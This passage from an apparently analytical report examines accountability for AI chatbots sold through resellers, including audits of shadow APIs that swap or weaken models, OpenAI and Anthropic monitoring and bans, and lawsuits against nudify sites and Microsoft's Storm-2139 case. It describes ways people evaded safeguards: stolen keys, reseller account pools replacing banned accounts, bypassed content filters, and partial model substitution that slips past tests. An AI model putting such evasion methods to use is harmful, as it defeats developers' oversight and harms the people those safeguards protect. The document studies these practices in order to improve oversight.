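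Meta did not defend the WhatsApp rule mainly as a safety measure, so the case doesn't show how a court would treat a real safety rule, but it does help show how the two differ. The WhatsApp rule applied to companies according to their type, regardless of how they behaved, and it exempted Meta's own assistant. After March, a company could also regain access by paying. A fee makes some sense if the problem is the load on Meta's servers, but not if the problem is a bot that gives children the wrong dose of medicine.

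By those standards, the stores' bans on nudify apps look like safety rules, because they name a harmful use and Apple and Google lose commission by enforcing them. The doubt is whether they are enforced evenly, particularly against Grok. Sherman and other campaigners want Grok removed from the stores, but the April testers left it off their list because its app had refused their requests.

The exclusion also had little side benefit for safety. It removed OpenAI and Microsoft, which anyone can find and sue. An operator like Dr Amina's could have called itself a clinic and its bot customer support, or connected a program to an ordinary WhatsApp account, which breaks the rules but needs no business account. The order to restore the old terms should not stop Meta from removing a fake doctor, since those terms let it act against businesses that broke its policies.

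The problem would return if a government told Apple, Google and Meta to keep an allow list of AI apps, as Google does for loan apps. Google doesn't offer payday loans, and in India and Kenya it took the list of acceptable lenders from a central bank. With AI apps, Google would decide which rivals to Gemini could reach Android phones, and Meta would decide which rivals to Meta AI could reach WhatsApp. A list kept by a public body would remove that conflict of interest, but outside China hardly any government has one for AI apps, and Kenya's experience suggests that building one could take a long time.

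## Controlled tests: how models behave behind resellers and custom chatbots

An app store search can turn up apps that make nude images, but it rarely shows whose model they use. To find out which model a reseller uses, researchers have bought access, sent the same questions to the reseller and the model developer's official API, and compared the answers. Others have tested custom GPTs, where the developer of the underlying model is already known.

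### Seventeen services and 187 papers

The audit in *Real Money, Fake Models* began with published research because many papers have public code that shows where it sends requests. Among papers accepted at two large AI conferences in 2024, the researchers found 92 projects that used a model through an API, 21 of which sent requests to a shadow API. They then searched code on GitHub for the same addresses and repeated the search with each new address they found. In total, they identified 17 services, used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

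Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four services had closed before the researchers wrote up their results. Eleven ran on the same family of free software, which manages keys and resale, so starting such a service probably takes little work.

Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where some developers don't sell access. The sample therefore shows which services academics used, not what share of wrappers or bots depend on a shadow API. But if researchers who publish their methods didn't check their supplier, the owner of a Telegram bot is unlikely to have done so.

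### The same questions, different answers

The team tested three of the services in depth between September and December 2025, choosing popular ones that offered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Eight models at each service gave the team 24 endpoints (combinations of service and model) to compare with the official APIs.

The largest gap came on questions from the US licensing exam for doctors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three services. One question described a patient in labour with heavy bleeding who asks for a transfer because the hospital can't handle high-risk pregnancies. The model answered correctly in all three runs through Google's API but gave the same wrong answer every time through all three services. Its score on legal questions was 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the services.

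One service's maths and science scores were on average within about three points of the official ones. Another scored 40 points below the official result on competition maths when it claimed to be serving Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers also sent disguised harmful requests and had another model score how harmful the replies were. GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 through one service and 0.02 through OpenAI, and 0.05 against 0.01 on a second set of requests. These ratios are large, but the scores are all very small. In the larger differences, the official model scored higher. On one type of request, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 officially and about 0.67 through the services, perhaps because a weakened model often fails to work out what a disguised request means. A safety researcher who tested Gemini through one of these services would have underestimated how dangerous it was.

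### What a fingerprint proves

A fingerprint test asks a model a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models. The researchers used a tool called LLMmap, which reports the closest match and how close it is. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At three more, it was the advertised model, but the match was unusually weak.

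Six of the eleven looked like something cheaper or weaker. At two services, for example, "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But four looked like a newer or larger model than the customer had requested, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini, and one looked like an earlier release of the requested model. A seller has no obvious reason to supply a more expensive model, so LLMmap may have misidentified some closely related models.

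However, the team also tested LLMmap on six endpoints of its own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a different one, and it raised a false alarm in only 3% of checks on the honest ones. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, not eleven. The calibration covered only three advertised models, so the error rate may be higher for others.

A mismatch is good evidence that the customer isn't getting the advertised model in its normal form, but weaker evidence of which model they are getting. The two services whose GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B lost only 2 to 8 points on competition maths, far less than one would expect from such a small model. A mismatch also doesn't show that the seller meant to deceive anyone, since the seller may have bought its access from another reseller.

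A fingerprint match proves even less. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services where its medical score fell sharply. The researchers suspect that the services used the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. If so, the wrong answers came from Google's model, running with settings the customer hadn't chosen.

All the findings on behaviour concern these three services. The other 14 could be better or worse.

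### Newer tests of resellers

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial resellers with software trained to recognise each model from its official answers. The software attributed 97% of GPT-5's official answers to GPT-5. For the nine resellers that offered GPT-5, the share of their GPT-5 answers attributed to the model ranged from 13% to 97%.

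The team also held 25-turn conversations and asked the model near the end to repeat details from earlier. GPT-4o repeated them correctly in all five runs through the official API, but in only one or two of five through one reseller. The reseller may have used a weaker model or silently dropped part of the conversation. Dr Amina could likewise lose the message in which a parent mentioned an allergy, and then give dangerous advice.

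The most recent test, by Wu and colleagues, covered 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in October 2026. It excluded services that demanded cryptocurrency or a large deposit, so the sample probably looks better than the market as a whole. The researchers asked 25 questions per model, five times each, and flagged a service if its accuracy differed clearly from the official API's. They flagged seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time, so the link with price is plausible but unproven. In the worst case, Claude Opus 5 got 41% right through the reseller and 100% through Anthropic.

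When the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six services failed again, three passed after failing the first time, and two failed after passing. One of these last two sometimes answered as if the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not been awarded yet, and at other times got the same questions right. This is consistent with the service sending some requests to an older model, in which case two users of the same bot might get answers from different models on the same evening.

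Resellers may also add text to requests. Five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that developers bill for) than the official API counted for identical requests. Hidden instructions could explain the difference, but so could inflated token counts. Added instructions can greatly affect accuracy. In an early trial, Claude Opus answered 6 of 40 questions correctly when the researchers told it to decline questions it couldn't answer, and 20 without that instruction.

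One result was reassuring. The researchers screened 3,332 replies to ordinary programming requests for malicious additions, such as harmful commands, and confirmed none.

### Custom chatbots and their host's own rules

OpenAI reviews custom GPTs before they enter its store. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested how well that worked.

The researchers searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", and managed to test 782 chatbots. For each one, GPT-4o wrote five direct requests for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, such as an essay for a student to hand in as their own work. GPT-4o then judged the replies, and a chatbot counted as in breach if even one reply violated the policy.

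By this standard, 459 chatbots (58.7%) broke the policy. The rate was 98% for romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. The overall rate depends heavily on the search words, so it isn't an estimate for the whole store. GPT-4o's judgments matched a human's on 39 of 40 replies to plain requests. Human judges barely agreed with one another when requests were disguised as stories, and the researchers left those requests out.

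To separate OpenAI's share of the violations from the operators', the team put the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT running GPT-4. The comparison worked for 688 chatbots, of which 382 had broken the policy. ChatGPT also broke it in 348 of those cases (91%) and complied in the other 34. In 14 further cases, ChatGPT broke the policy and the custom chatbot complied. The researchers conclude that most violations come from the underlying model and that customising it mainly amplifies them.

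That is convincing for homework, because ChatGPT will write an essay for anyone who asks, but less so for romance. OpenAI's rule banned chatbots "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". An operator who publishes a chatbot as a girlfriend clearly breaks that rule, but ChatGPT doesn't break it by responding romantically to one tester. Some romantic chatbots also linked to other companies' services, and only the operator could have added those links. The 91% therefore probably overstates OpenAI's share of the blame.

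The researchers sent OpenAI their evidence. Five days later the company expressed interest and asked them to report each chatbot through a public form, which was impractical for hundreds of them. After two more weeks, seven of the reported chatbots were gone. Writing the requests and judging the replies had cost $10.06 for all 782 chatbots, or just over a cent each, so cost can't explain why so few were gone.

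The same method would be harder to use on Dr Amina. The study didn't cover medical chatbots, and the researchers say that testing them would require experts to check the judging. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) rebuilt organisations' chatbots and tested them against the organisations' own policies. Even strong judge models struggled when several rules applied to one reply, and the estimated error rate depended on which model did the judging.

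### Whose mistake was it?

Suppose the family in Seville has a screenshot of the bot tripling the dose. At least five different failures could have produced it.

| What went wrong | Who is mainly at fault | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The advertised model got the dose wrong | Model developer | The developer's log of the request and answer |
| The operator's instructions removed a warning | Operator | The hidden instructions as the operator wrote them |
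| The reseller added instructions, dropped part of the chat or cut back the reasoning | Reseller | The operator's request beside the one the developer received |
| The reseller used another model | Reseller | The reseller's own records |
| Someone edited the answer on its way back | Reseller or operator | The developer's log beside the screenshot |

Neither the screenshot nor a later test of the reseller can distinguish between them. A test measures how the service usually behaves, but the family needs to know about one message. If a reseller sends half its requests to a cheaper model, even a perfect test leaves a 50% chance that the cheaper model wrote that answer.

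This strengthens the developer's argument that its model did not write the answer. It also gives the operator, if anyone finds it, the excuse that it paid for a better model than it got. Without records that connect the answer to a particular request, a court has no sound basis for dividing the blame between them. The developer probably has such records, but as the most likely target of a claim, it has little reason to volunteer them.

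### Disclosure, signatures and outside testing

The simplest remedy is to make everyone in the chain state which model they use and where they get it. *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends that researchers report this, along with the address they used and the date. Disclosure would help with honest operators, but a reseller controls the model name that its software returns, and some now display "model verification passed" badges that customers can't check.

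A digital signature is harder to fake. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a way to add signatures to existing APIs:

1. The model developer's server computes a hash of the request it received and another of its answer.
2. It signs the two hashes together with a private key and attaches the signature to the answer.
3. Anyone with the developer's public key can check that the answer belongs to that request.

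If a reseller changes a word of the answer, the check fails. If it adds instructions to the request, the first hash no longer matches what the operator sent, unless the operator has agreed to accept a signed receipt for the change. The scheme therefore covers most of the possible reseller faults in the table.

But, as Guan points out, it doesn't prove which model ran, that there were no hidden instructions, or that the signer was honest. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes that the company running the model also sign a statement of which model it was. This is one person's draft, not an agreed internet standard, and it still relies on the company's word.

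The last step is the weakest, because a signature would reach the operator's server but the parent on Telegram sees only text, and an operator with something to hide would not pass the signature on. In a post called *Feature request* on OpenAI's forum, a programmer has suggested something easier to use, a link to a page where OpenAI confirms that it returned a particular output. The account holder would create the link, so it would protect an honest operator from a false accusation but would not help the parent. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware would have no outside company to sign anything.

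Signatures could still help a court if the large developers added them to every answer. The court could then hold an identifiable operator responsible for an answer if the operator couldn't produce its signature, whichever model wrote it. The EU's new product liability rules use a similar presumption against companies that refuse to disclose evidence.

Independent testing needs nobody's cooperation, and several websites already offer it for resellers. Its main weakness is partial substitution. Wu and colleagues simulated a reseller that replaced some of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model. Their test detected the substitution 4% of the time when a quarter of the answers were replaced and 78% of the time when half were. Fingerprints can also miss a compressed version of the right model, according to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*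 (2025). That paper's own test can detect compression, but it requires running a copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for GPT-6 or Claude. Resellers and operators that recognise a test can also cheat on it.

Tests are therefore more useful for choosing suppliers than for settling a dispute afterwards. OpenAI now requires resellers to get its approval. It could test each approved reseller every week with new questions and compare the answers with its own logs. Unlike an outside tester, it would know whether each question had reached its servers. These tests would not cover shadow APIs whose operators never applied for approval.

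## Model developers' own records: monitoring and banning accounts

Unlike outside testers, model developers can see which requests reached their models and which account paid for them. They have used this information to ban millions of accounts, but nearly all the evidence on how well the bans work comes from the developers themselves.

### From sign-up to ban

A new customer can often start using a developer's models without proving its identity. OpenAI asks for verification only for certain products and models, and customers who fail can keep the access they already have, according to its *API Organization Verification*. A business may have to give its legal name, address and registration number. An individual has to show a physical government-issued ID and sometimes take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which should make it harder for a banned customer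 to return. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks, which the company is introducing "for a few use cases".

Software called a classifier scores requests for signs of misuse. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, looks at how often a customer's traffic triggers the classifier, how serious the content is, and whether the misuse seems deliberate, for example because the customer repeatedly tries to get around the model's safeguards. A second AI model usually reviews a sample of what the classifier flags, and staff step in when that review is too uncertain. Microsoft then emails the customer, who can normally explain or fix the problem before losing access.

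OpenAI's penalties also rise in steps. Under the system it introduced with GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email if a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level. If these requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI can also hold back an answer while it runs further checks. Google's *Additional usage policies* lists an email, temporary limits, suspension and finally account closure, which can extend to the customer's other Google services.

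A week's warning helps an honest operator find the users causing trouble, but it also gives a dishonest operator time to arrange another supplier.

Dr Amina's operator might never get a warning. OpenAI currently blocks individual users only for suspicious biology and chemistry requests, and Google's examples of violations are hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content. A question about a child's fever doesn't fit well into any of these categories. Searching hidden instructions, as in the audit suggested earlier, would probably reveal the bot, but the companies don't mention such a search when they describe their monitoring.

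### What developers keep, and for how long

| Service | What the developer keeps | How long | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Logs that may include prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days | Customers OpenAI approves for reduced logging |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and answers | 30 days, longer if flagged | Some large customers, since September 2026 |
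| Google's Gemini API | Prompts, added context and answers | 55 days | No exemption stated |
| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models | Prompts that look suspicious | Up to 90 days | Customers with a negotiated master agreement |

Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. OpenAI can keep logs longer than 30 days if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. But a fake doctor's conversations probably wouldn't be flagged. If the family in Seville took ten weeks to find the right company and write to it, the ordinary logs at OpenAI and in Google's Gemini API would already be gone.

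The exemptions mostly favour large, identifiable customers. By default, Google exempts companies with a Google Cloud Master Agreement from prompt logging for its ordinary models. OpenAI approves exemptions case by case and makes exempt customers responsible for their users' compliance. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate when it switches off human review. A large wrapper company with an exemption could therefore have millions of users whose conversations get less scrutiny than those on a homework app run by two people.

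### Ten thousand users on one key

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bot serves 10,000 people through one API key and each sends 30 messages a month. If 20 of them use it only to write scam messages, they send 600 of the 300,000 messages, or 0.2%. A developer that investigates only accounts where more than 1% of traffic is bad would not investigate this one. To reach 1%, the bot would need 100 scammers, or the same 20 would have to send about 150 messages a month each.

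Lowering the limit doesn't help much, because classifiers make mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 200, it adds about 1,500 false alarms a month to the 600 real ones, so 0.7% of the account's messages are flagged. An account that sent only harmless messages would have 0.5% flagged, so a limit low enough to catch the bot would come close to catching everyone.

The developer can pick out the scammers if the operator attaches an identifier to each request, a code that stays the same for each user without revealing a name. All 30 of a scammer's monthly messages are then flagged under one code, while an ordinary user gets a false alarm about once every seven months. The developer can block the 20 scammers and leave the other 9,980 users alone. Without identifiers, it can only close the operator's account, which cuts off all 10,000. Real errors are less evenly spread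 than in this example, and a nurse who often asks about overdoses would trigger far more false alarms than most people.

OpenAI makes user identifiers optional and recommends that operators create them by scrambling an email address or user number. Microsoft's report on potentially abusive users also depends on information that customers choose to send, according to *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)*. Companies that sell access to several developers' models can pass identifiers along, and Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how to do so for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. At OpenRouter, a similar service, requests without an identifier share one identity for the whole account, so one person's violation can affect all of a customer's users.

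OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier. An operator could give a wrongly blocked user a new identifier, but a rightly blocked user would ask for one too.

The larger weakness is that the operator supplies the codes. They help an honest operator deal with a few bad users, but they don't help when the operator is running the scam or omits the codes to protect paying customers. Developers could require the codes from any account whose traffic clearly comes from many people, and treat missing codes as a reason to investigate.

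### Millions of bans, a few dozen cases

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Users filed 398,000 appeals, about one for every 29 bans, and won 42,000 of them. If people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The real number is probably much lower, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal.

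The total covers consumer and business accounts and every kind of breach, including use from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, so it doesn't show how many wrappers or resellers lost access. It also counts accounts, and one person can hold thousands, so it has the same flaw as India's totals for loan apps.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes such a case. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of under 700 exchanges each. The companies bought access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced each banned account with a new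 one. Bans probably do as little harm to such a reseller as removals did to the operator in the earlier example that kept a spare app listed.

Investigators connected the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and data attached to the requests. Other companies had seen some of the same activity. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but after more than 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

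The case shows that a developer can trace a large, disguised network if it tries hard enough. But Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to investigate distillation, which copies its product. It loses much less from a bot that gives parents bad advice, so it has less reason to investigate one.

OpenAI's closest case to an informal intermediary is a romance scam that targeted Indonesian men and very likely operated from Cambodia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. Social media ads led men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent them to Telegram. There, human scammers and automated replies pressed them to pay for a series of invented "missions". The group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

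The scammers also used ChatGPT for office work, asking it for help connecting to OpenAI's API and having it write daily reports estimating how much they could extract from each victim. Investigators learned far more from these requests than they could have from the receptionist's chats. They would have learned much less about an operator that used only the API and kept its financial records in a spreadsheet.

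OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian case, in which the first lead came from WhatsApp. The network used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, so each company could see a different part of the operation. In both cases OpenAI relied on the scammers' own messages to estimate the harm and could not verify the losses. It didn't give a start date for either operation, so readers cannot tell how long monitoring had missed them.

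Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the customer's identity would not have helped, because the account belonged to a real company that had done nothing wrong. One member of the same suspected criminal group had also scanned 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys left in their code. Microsoft has sued a group accused of selling stolen access.

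These reports help explain how misuse works, but the companies choose which cases to include. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, far fewer than Anthropic's millions of bans. Neither company estimates how much misuse it failed to find. Spies, organised scammers and rival AI companies may dominate the reports because they do the most harm, are easiest to recognise, or make the best stories. Whatever the reason, small cases, such as a fake paediatrician with 300 users, are unlikely to appear.

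### What outsiders have found

Few outsiders have checked any of this. In 2026, Okta, which sells login and sign-up software, looked for cut-price access to AI models and found more than half a dozen services advertising on underground forums and messaging apps. One told customers that it passed their requests through a pool of accounts holding free introductory credit, and charged 5% to 15% of the official price. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users. A second service also exposed its user count, which was under 1,000.

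Okta reported its findings to Anthropic and to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that one of the services used. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of one of that service's websites, but by 16 July it had declined to act on another. Okta didn't say what Anthropic did. Okta sells the kind of stronger sign-up check it recommends, but the user counts came from the services' own servers. Those counts show that small resellers could still find customers months after Anthropic described how it tracks such networks.

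The test of custom GPTs described earlier is another outside check. OpenAI hosts those chatbots itself, so a lack of information doesn't explain its slow response to the researchers' evidence.

### Vetted access as a private licence

Developers have begun to limit their most capable models to approved customers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 is on general sale and uses the same underlying model with additional safeguards. OpenAI has a special access programme for life science customers who need a less restricted version of its services.

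This resembles a licence, because a customer applies, the company examines it, and approval can be withdrawn. It also avoids a weakness of Kenya's system, where an unlicensed lender can still lend, because a customer without approval can't use Mythos unless it steals or borrows someone else's access. But the developer writes the criteria and judges the applicants, and a rejected applicant has no right to a review like the one Kenya's regulations give a lender that loses its licence.

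Only one misuse case in Anthropic's September report, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but the report covered December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 only came out in June. Criminals may also have seen no need to pay for it when cheaper models were good enough.

Vetted access will therefore do little about most informal intermediaries, because Dr Amina, a scam writer and a homework helper all run well on an ordinary model. Developers could extend vetting to every API customer, in effect creating a private version of Kenya's register. This would probably keep out many anonymous operators, but also honest developers who lack the right documents.

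### Customers object to the logs

The strongest resistance to monitoring has come from large companies. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reported that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, overriding earlier agreements not to store them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks consist of hundreds of slight variations on one request and others unfold across many conversations, so a system that checks each request without storing it will miss them. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can see flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

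Customers in finance, health care and law said they couldn't accept this. Many work under rules about who may see client information, and they would have to notify clients and rewrite contracts if another company stored it. On 19 August 2026, OpenAI offered them an alternative in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Customers would keep the data on their own systems, and OpenAI's software would look for patterns across requests. OpenAI's staff would learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

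Anthropic followed within two weeks. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) described the change as a retreat after pressure from customers. The original rule had lasted 12 weeks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the new system, in which eligible customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts. Automated checks send warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

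Sending the warning to the customer suits a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen key, but it would work poorly if the customer were running a scam. Axios reports that Anthropic will still be able to police malicious use, but the company didn't explain in its announcement what happens when a customer ignores a warning. OpenAI's version seems safer here because OpenAI also receives a signal and can use it to decide whether to act.

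Individual developers object more to the identity checks. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, complains that customers must hand over biometric data that could leak if the firm holding it goes bankrupt or gets hacked. Anthropic says that a specialist company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic uses them only to confirm who someone is. This limits how the data is used but doesn't remove the risk of a breach at Persona.

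Small customers also have less help when monitoring makes a mistake, because they lack the support contacts a large bank would have. Le (2026), who was using free startup credits on Azure, wrote on Microsoft's forum that the service had blocked new models for days and that paying for support was not an option. A Microsoft moderator replied that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the account.

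The users of these bots have the most at stake but have had no part in this argument. A parent who writes to Dr Amina doesn't know that a model developer may store the conversation, and has never agreed to it. Scrambling identifiers hides the parent's name but not the details typed into the chat. Storing conversations for less time would better protect parents' privacy, but would also destroy the evidence they need if the bot harms their child.

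### Operators who leave the monitored models

These controls work only when requests reach the developer's servers. An operator that loses its account can move to another developer, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who used several companies' models at once and a banned influence operation that came back. Developers can limit this by sharing what they know about banned networks, as OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do. Sharing doesn't help against an operator that uses an open-weight model, though a company that rents it hardware or hosts the model could still refuse to serve it.

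There is little evidence on how often operators do this. Only four of the 149 Android apps described earlier ran a local model. One user linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on a large campaign against critics of the government. From those reports, OpenAI concluded that the campaign involved at least hundreds of staff and ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers. When ChatGPT refused to help plan an attack on Japan's prime minister, the campaign's staff apparently went ahead without its help.

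Yet many people seem to stay on monitored services because they want a better or more convenient model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT through software that hides a user's location, although open-weight Chinese models were freely available. OpenAI couldn't tell why they chose ChatGPT. Its records also cover only people who used ChatGPT, so it can't tell from them how many others had already left.

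Nudify apps depend less on the large developers. The Telegram bot network that Sensity exposed in 2020 was producing fake nude images before OpenAI sold image generation through an API. At least one app in the 2026 store searches used a commercial model, xAI's Grok. The other apps' model suppliers are mostly unknown because the testers recorded the apps' output but not which models they ran on. A developer cannot tighten the safeguards in a copy of a model that an operator has already downloaded.

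Closing an account can also leave users worse off. If Dr Amina's operator replaced a leading model with a small open-weight one, parents would see the same name and the same confident tone, but the answers might be wrong more often. Testers got much weaker medical answers through shadow APIs, which suggests how large the drop could be. This is no reason to keep a nudify app's account open, since a worse product harms fewer people. With a health bot, a developer might do more good by first making its model refuse, whatever the operator's instructions, to claim to be a doctor or to recommend doses without a warning.

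Developers could measure how often banned operators move elsewhere. When they close an account whose hidden instructions name a public bot, they could message that bot a week and a month later to see whether it still replies and, if so, test which model it uses.

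## Court and regulator cases: who has been made to answer

A model developer acting alone can do little more than close an account. Courts and regulators can make a payment company name its customer, take away a website owner's domain name, and fine the owner. Since 2024, government lawyers, regulators, companies and bereaved parents have used these powers, or asked courts to use them, against parties at nearly every stage of the AI supply chain.

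### Operators: the nudify websites

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of the 16 most-visited websites for making fake nude images. Chiu's deputy, Yvonne Meré, explained in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) that the images carry no mark showing which site made them. That would have made it very hard for victims to sue on their own. A public lawyer doesn't have to match an image to a site, because the site's own offer to make such images is evidence of an unlawful business. Chiu relied on state and federal laws against deepfake, revenge and child pornography, and on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public lawyers seek penalties from businesses that break other laws.

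The San Francisco City Attorney's office knew only some of the websites' owners at first. Its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) named five companies and one man as defendants, along with 50 unnamed "Does" whom it could identify later. According to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*, the office traced operators partly by contacting the search and payment companies they used. By March 2025 it had added an Estonian company and four more people to the case.

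The first result came that May, when Briver LLC, which had run two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites. The ban also binds its owners. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) says some domain registrars, the companies that register web addresses, helped take sites down. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports an update Chiu gave in February 2026. Eleven sites had closed, "at least in California". His office had served papers on eight defendants, and Richard Tang had become the second defendant to settle. The office expected to win by default against three companies and was still trying to serve one man.

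The ban on Briver's owners probably matters more than the $100,000, because they would be defying a court if they reopened under another name, whereas a store removal applies only to one listing. But the ban only works on people the city can find. The closures are also limited, because a site that blocks Californians can go on serving everyone else.

A court can issue a default judgment when the defendant never appears. Such a judgment is easy to get, but the money is hard to collect. In April 2026 Spotify and several music companies won a $322 million default judgment against Anna's Archive, an online library of pirated works. According to Bloomberg Law's *Spotify, Publishers Win $322 Million From Illicit Liberian Site* (2026), they were unlikely ever to collect it. The useful part was an order telling hosting companies and internet providers to shut the sites down. A default judgment against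 a nudify site could be useful for the same reason, if it covers the companies that keep the site online.

The Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reported that legal experts had warned the suit could raise free-speech challenges. Briver settled without litigating the issue, and companies that never appear in court won't raise it.

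### A fine for a company that was closing

Itai Tech, one of the three companies facing default in San Francisco, was registered in Britain, where the regulator had more success. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, opened a case in May 2025 over the company's site Undress.cc. It fined the company £50,000 because the site had no proper age checks to keep children away from pornography. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported another £5,000 fine for ignoring requests for information.

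An age-check duty is much easier to enforce than a ban on harmful images, because an inspector can test it by visiting the site. Ofcom did not have to prove anything about the women in the pictures. Similarly, a regulator that wanted to stop Dr Amina, the Telegram bot posing as a paediatrician, might have more success enforcing the rule that a chatbot must disclose it is an AI than claiming that the bot gave bad advice.

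By the time Ofcom fined it, Itai Tech had blocked British users and applied to be struck off the company register. Ofcom took the block into account when it set the amount. It is unclear whether the company ever paid, and it can't pay once it has been dissolved. This is an example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. Registration gave Ofcom a company to fine, but the owners could dissolve it for far less than £55,000.

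In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the operator of another nudify service, Clothoff, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority identified the operator as a company in the British Virgin Islands, but its order did not name the people behind the company.

### When the injured party is a large company

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of ten unidentified resellers in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network it calls Storm-2139, made up of people who built tools for abusing AI services, others who adapted and supplied those tools, and users. According to Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025), the group used stolen customer credentials to access the services, bypassed the safeguards, and sold access along with instructions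 for making sexual images of celebrities.

Microsoft accused the operators of an Azure abuse network of breaking US law and its own usage rules. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) classifies the case as a trademark suit and reports that by 10 January 2025 the judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft had not yet publicly named any defendants. It said the filing also helped it gather information about the network. In February 2025 it named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, while the other defendants stayed anonymous.

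Microsoft told the court it was protecting its customers and the public as well as itself, but it also had a commercial reason to sue, since the group was stealing a service it sells. TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes* reports Microsoft's own assessment that the seizure disrupted the group's ability to run its business. None of the four is known to have paid anything, and an American judgment would be close to worthless in Iran. The trade continued, and in 2026 Okta found other sellers of cut-price access.

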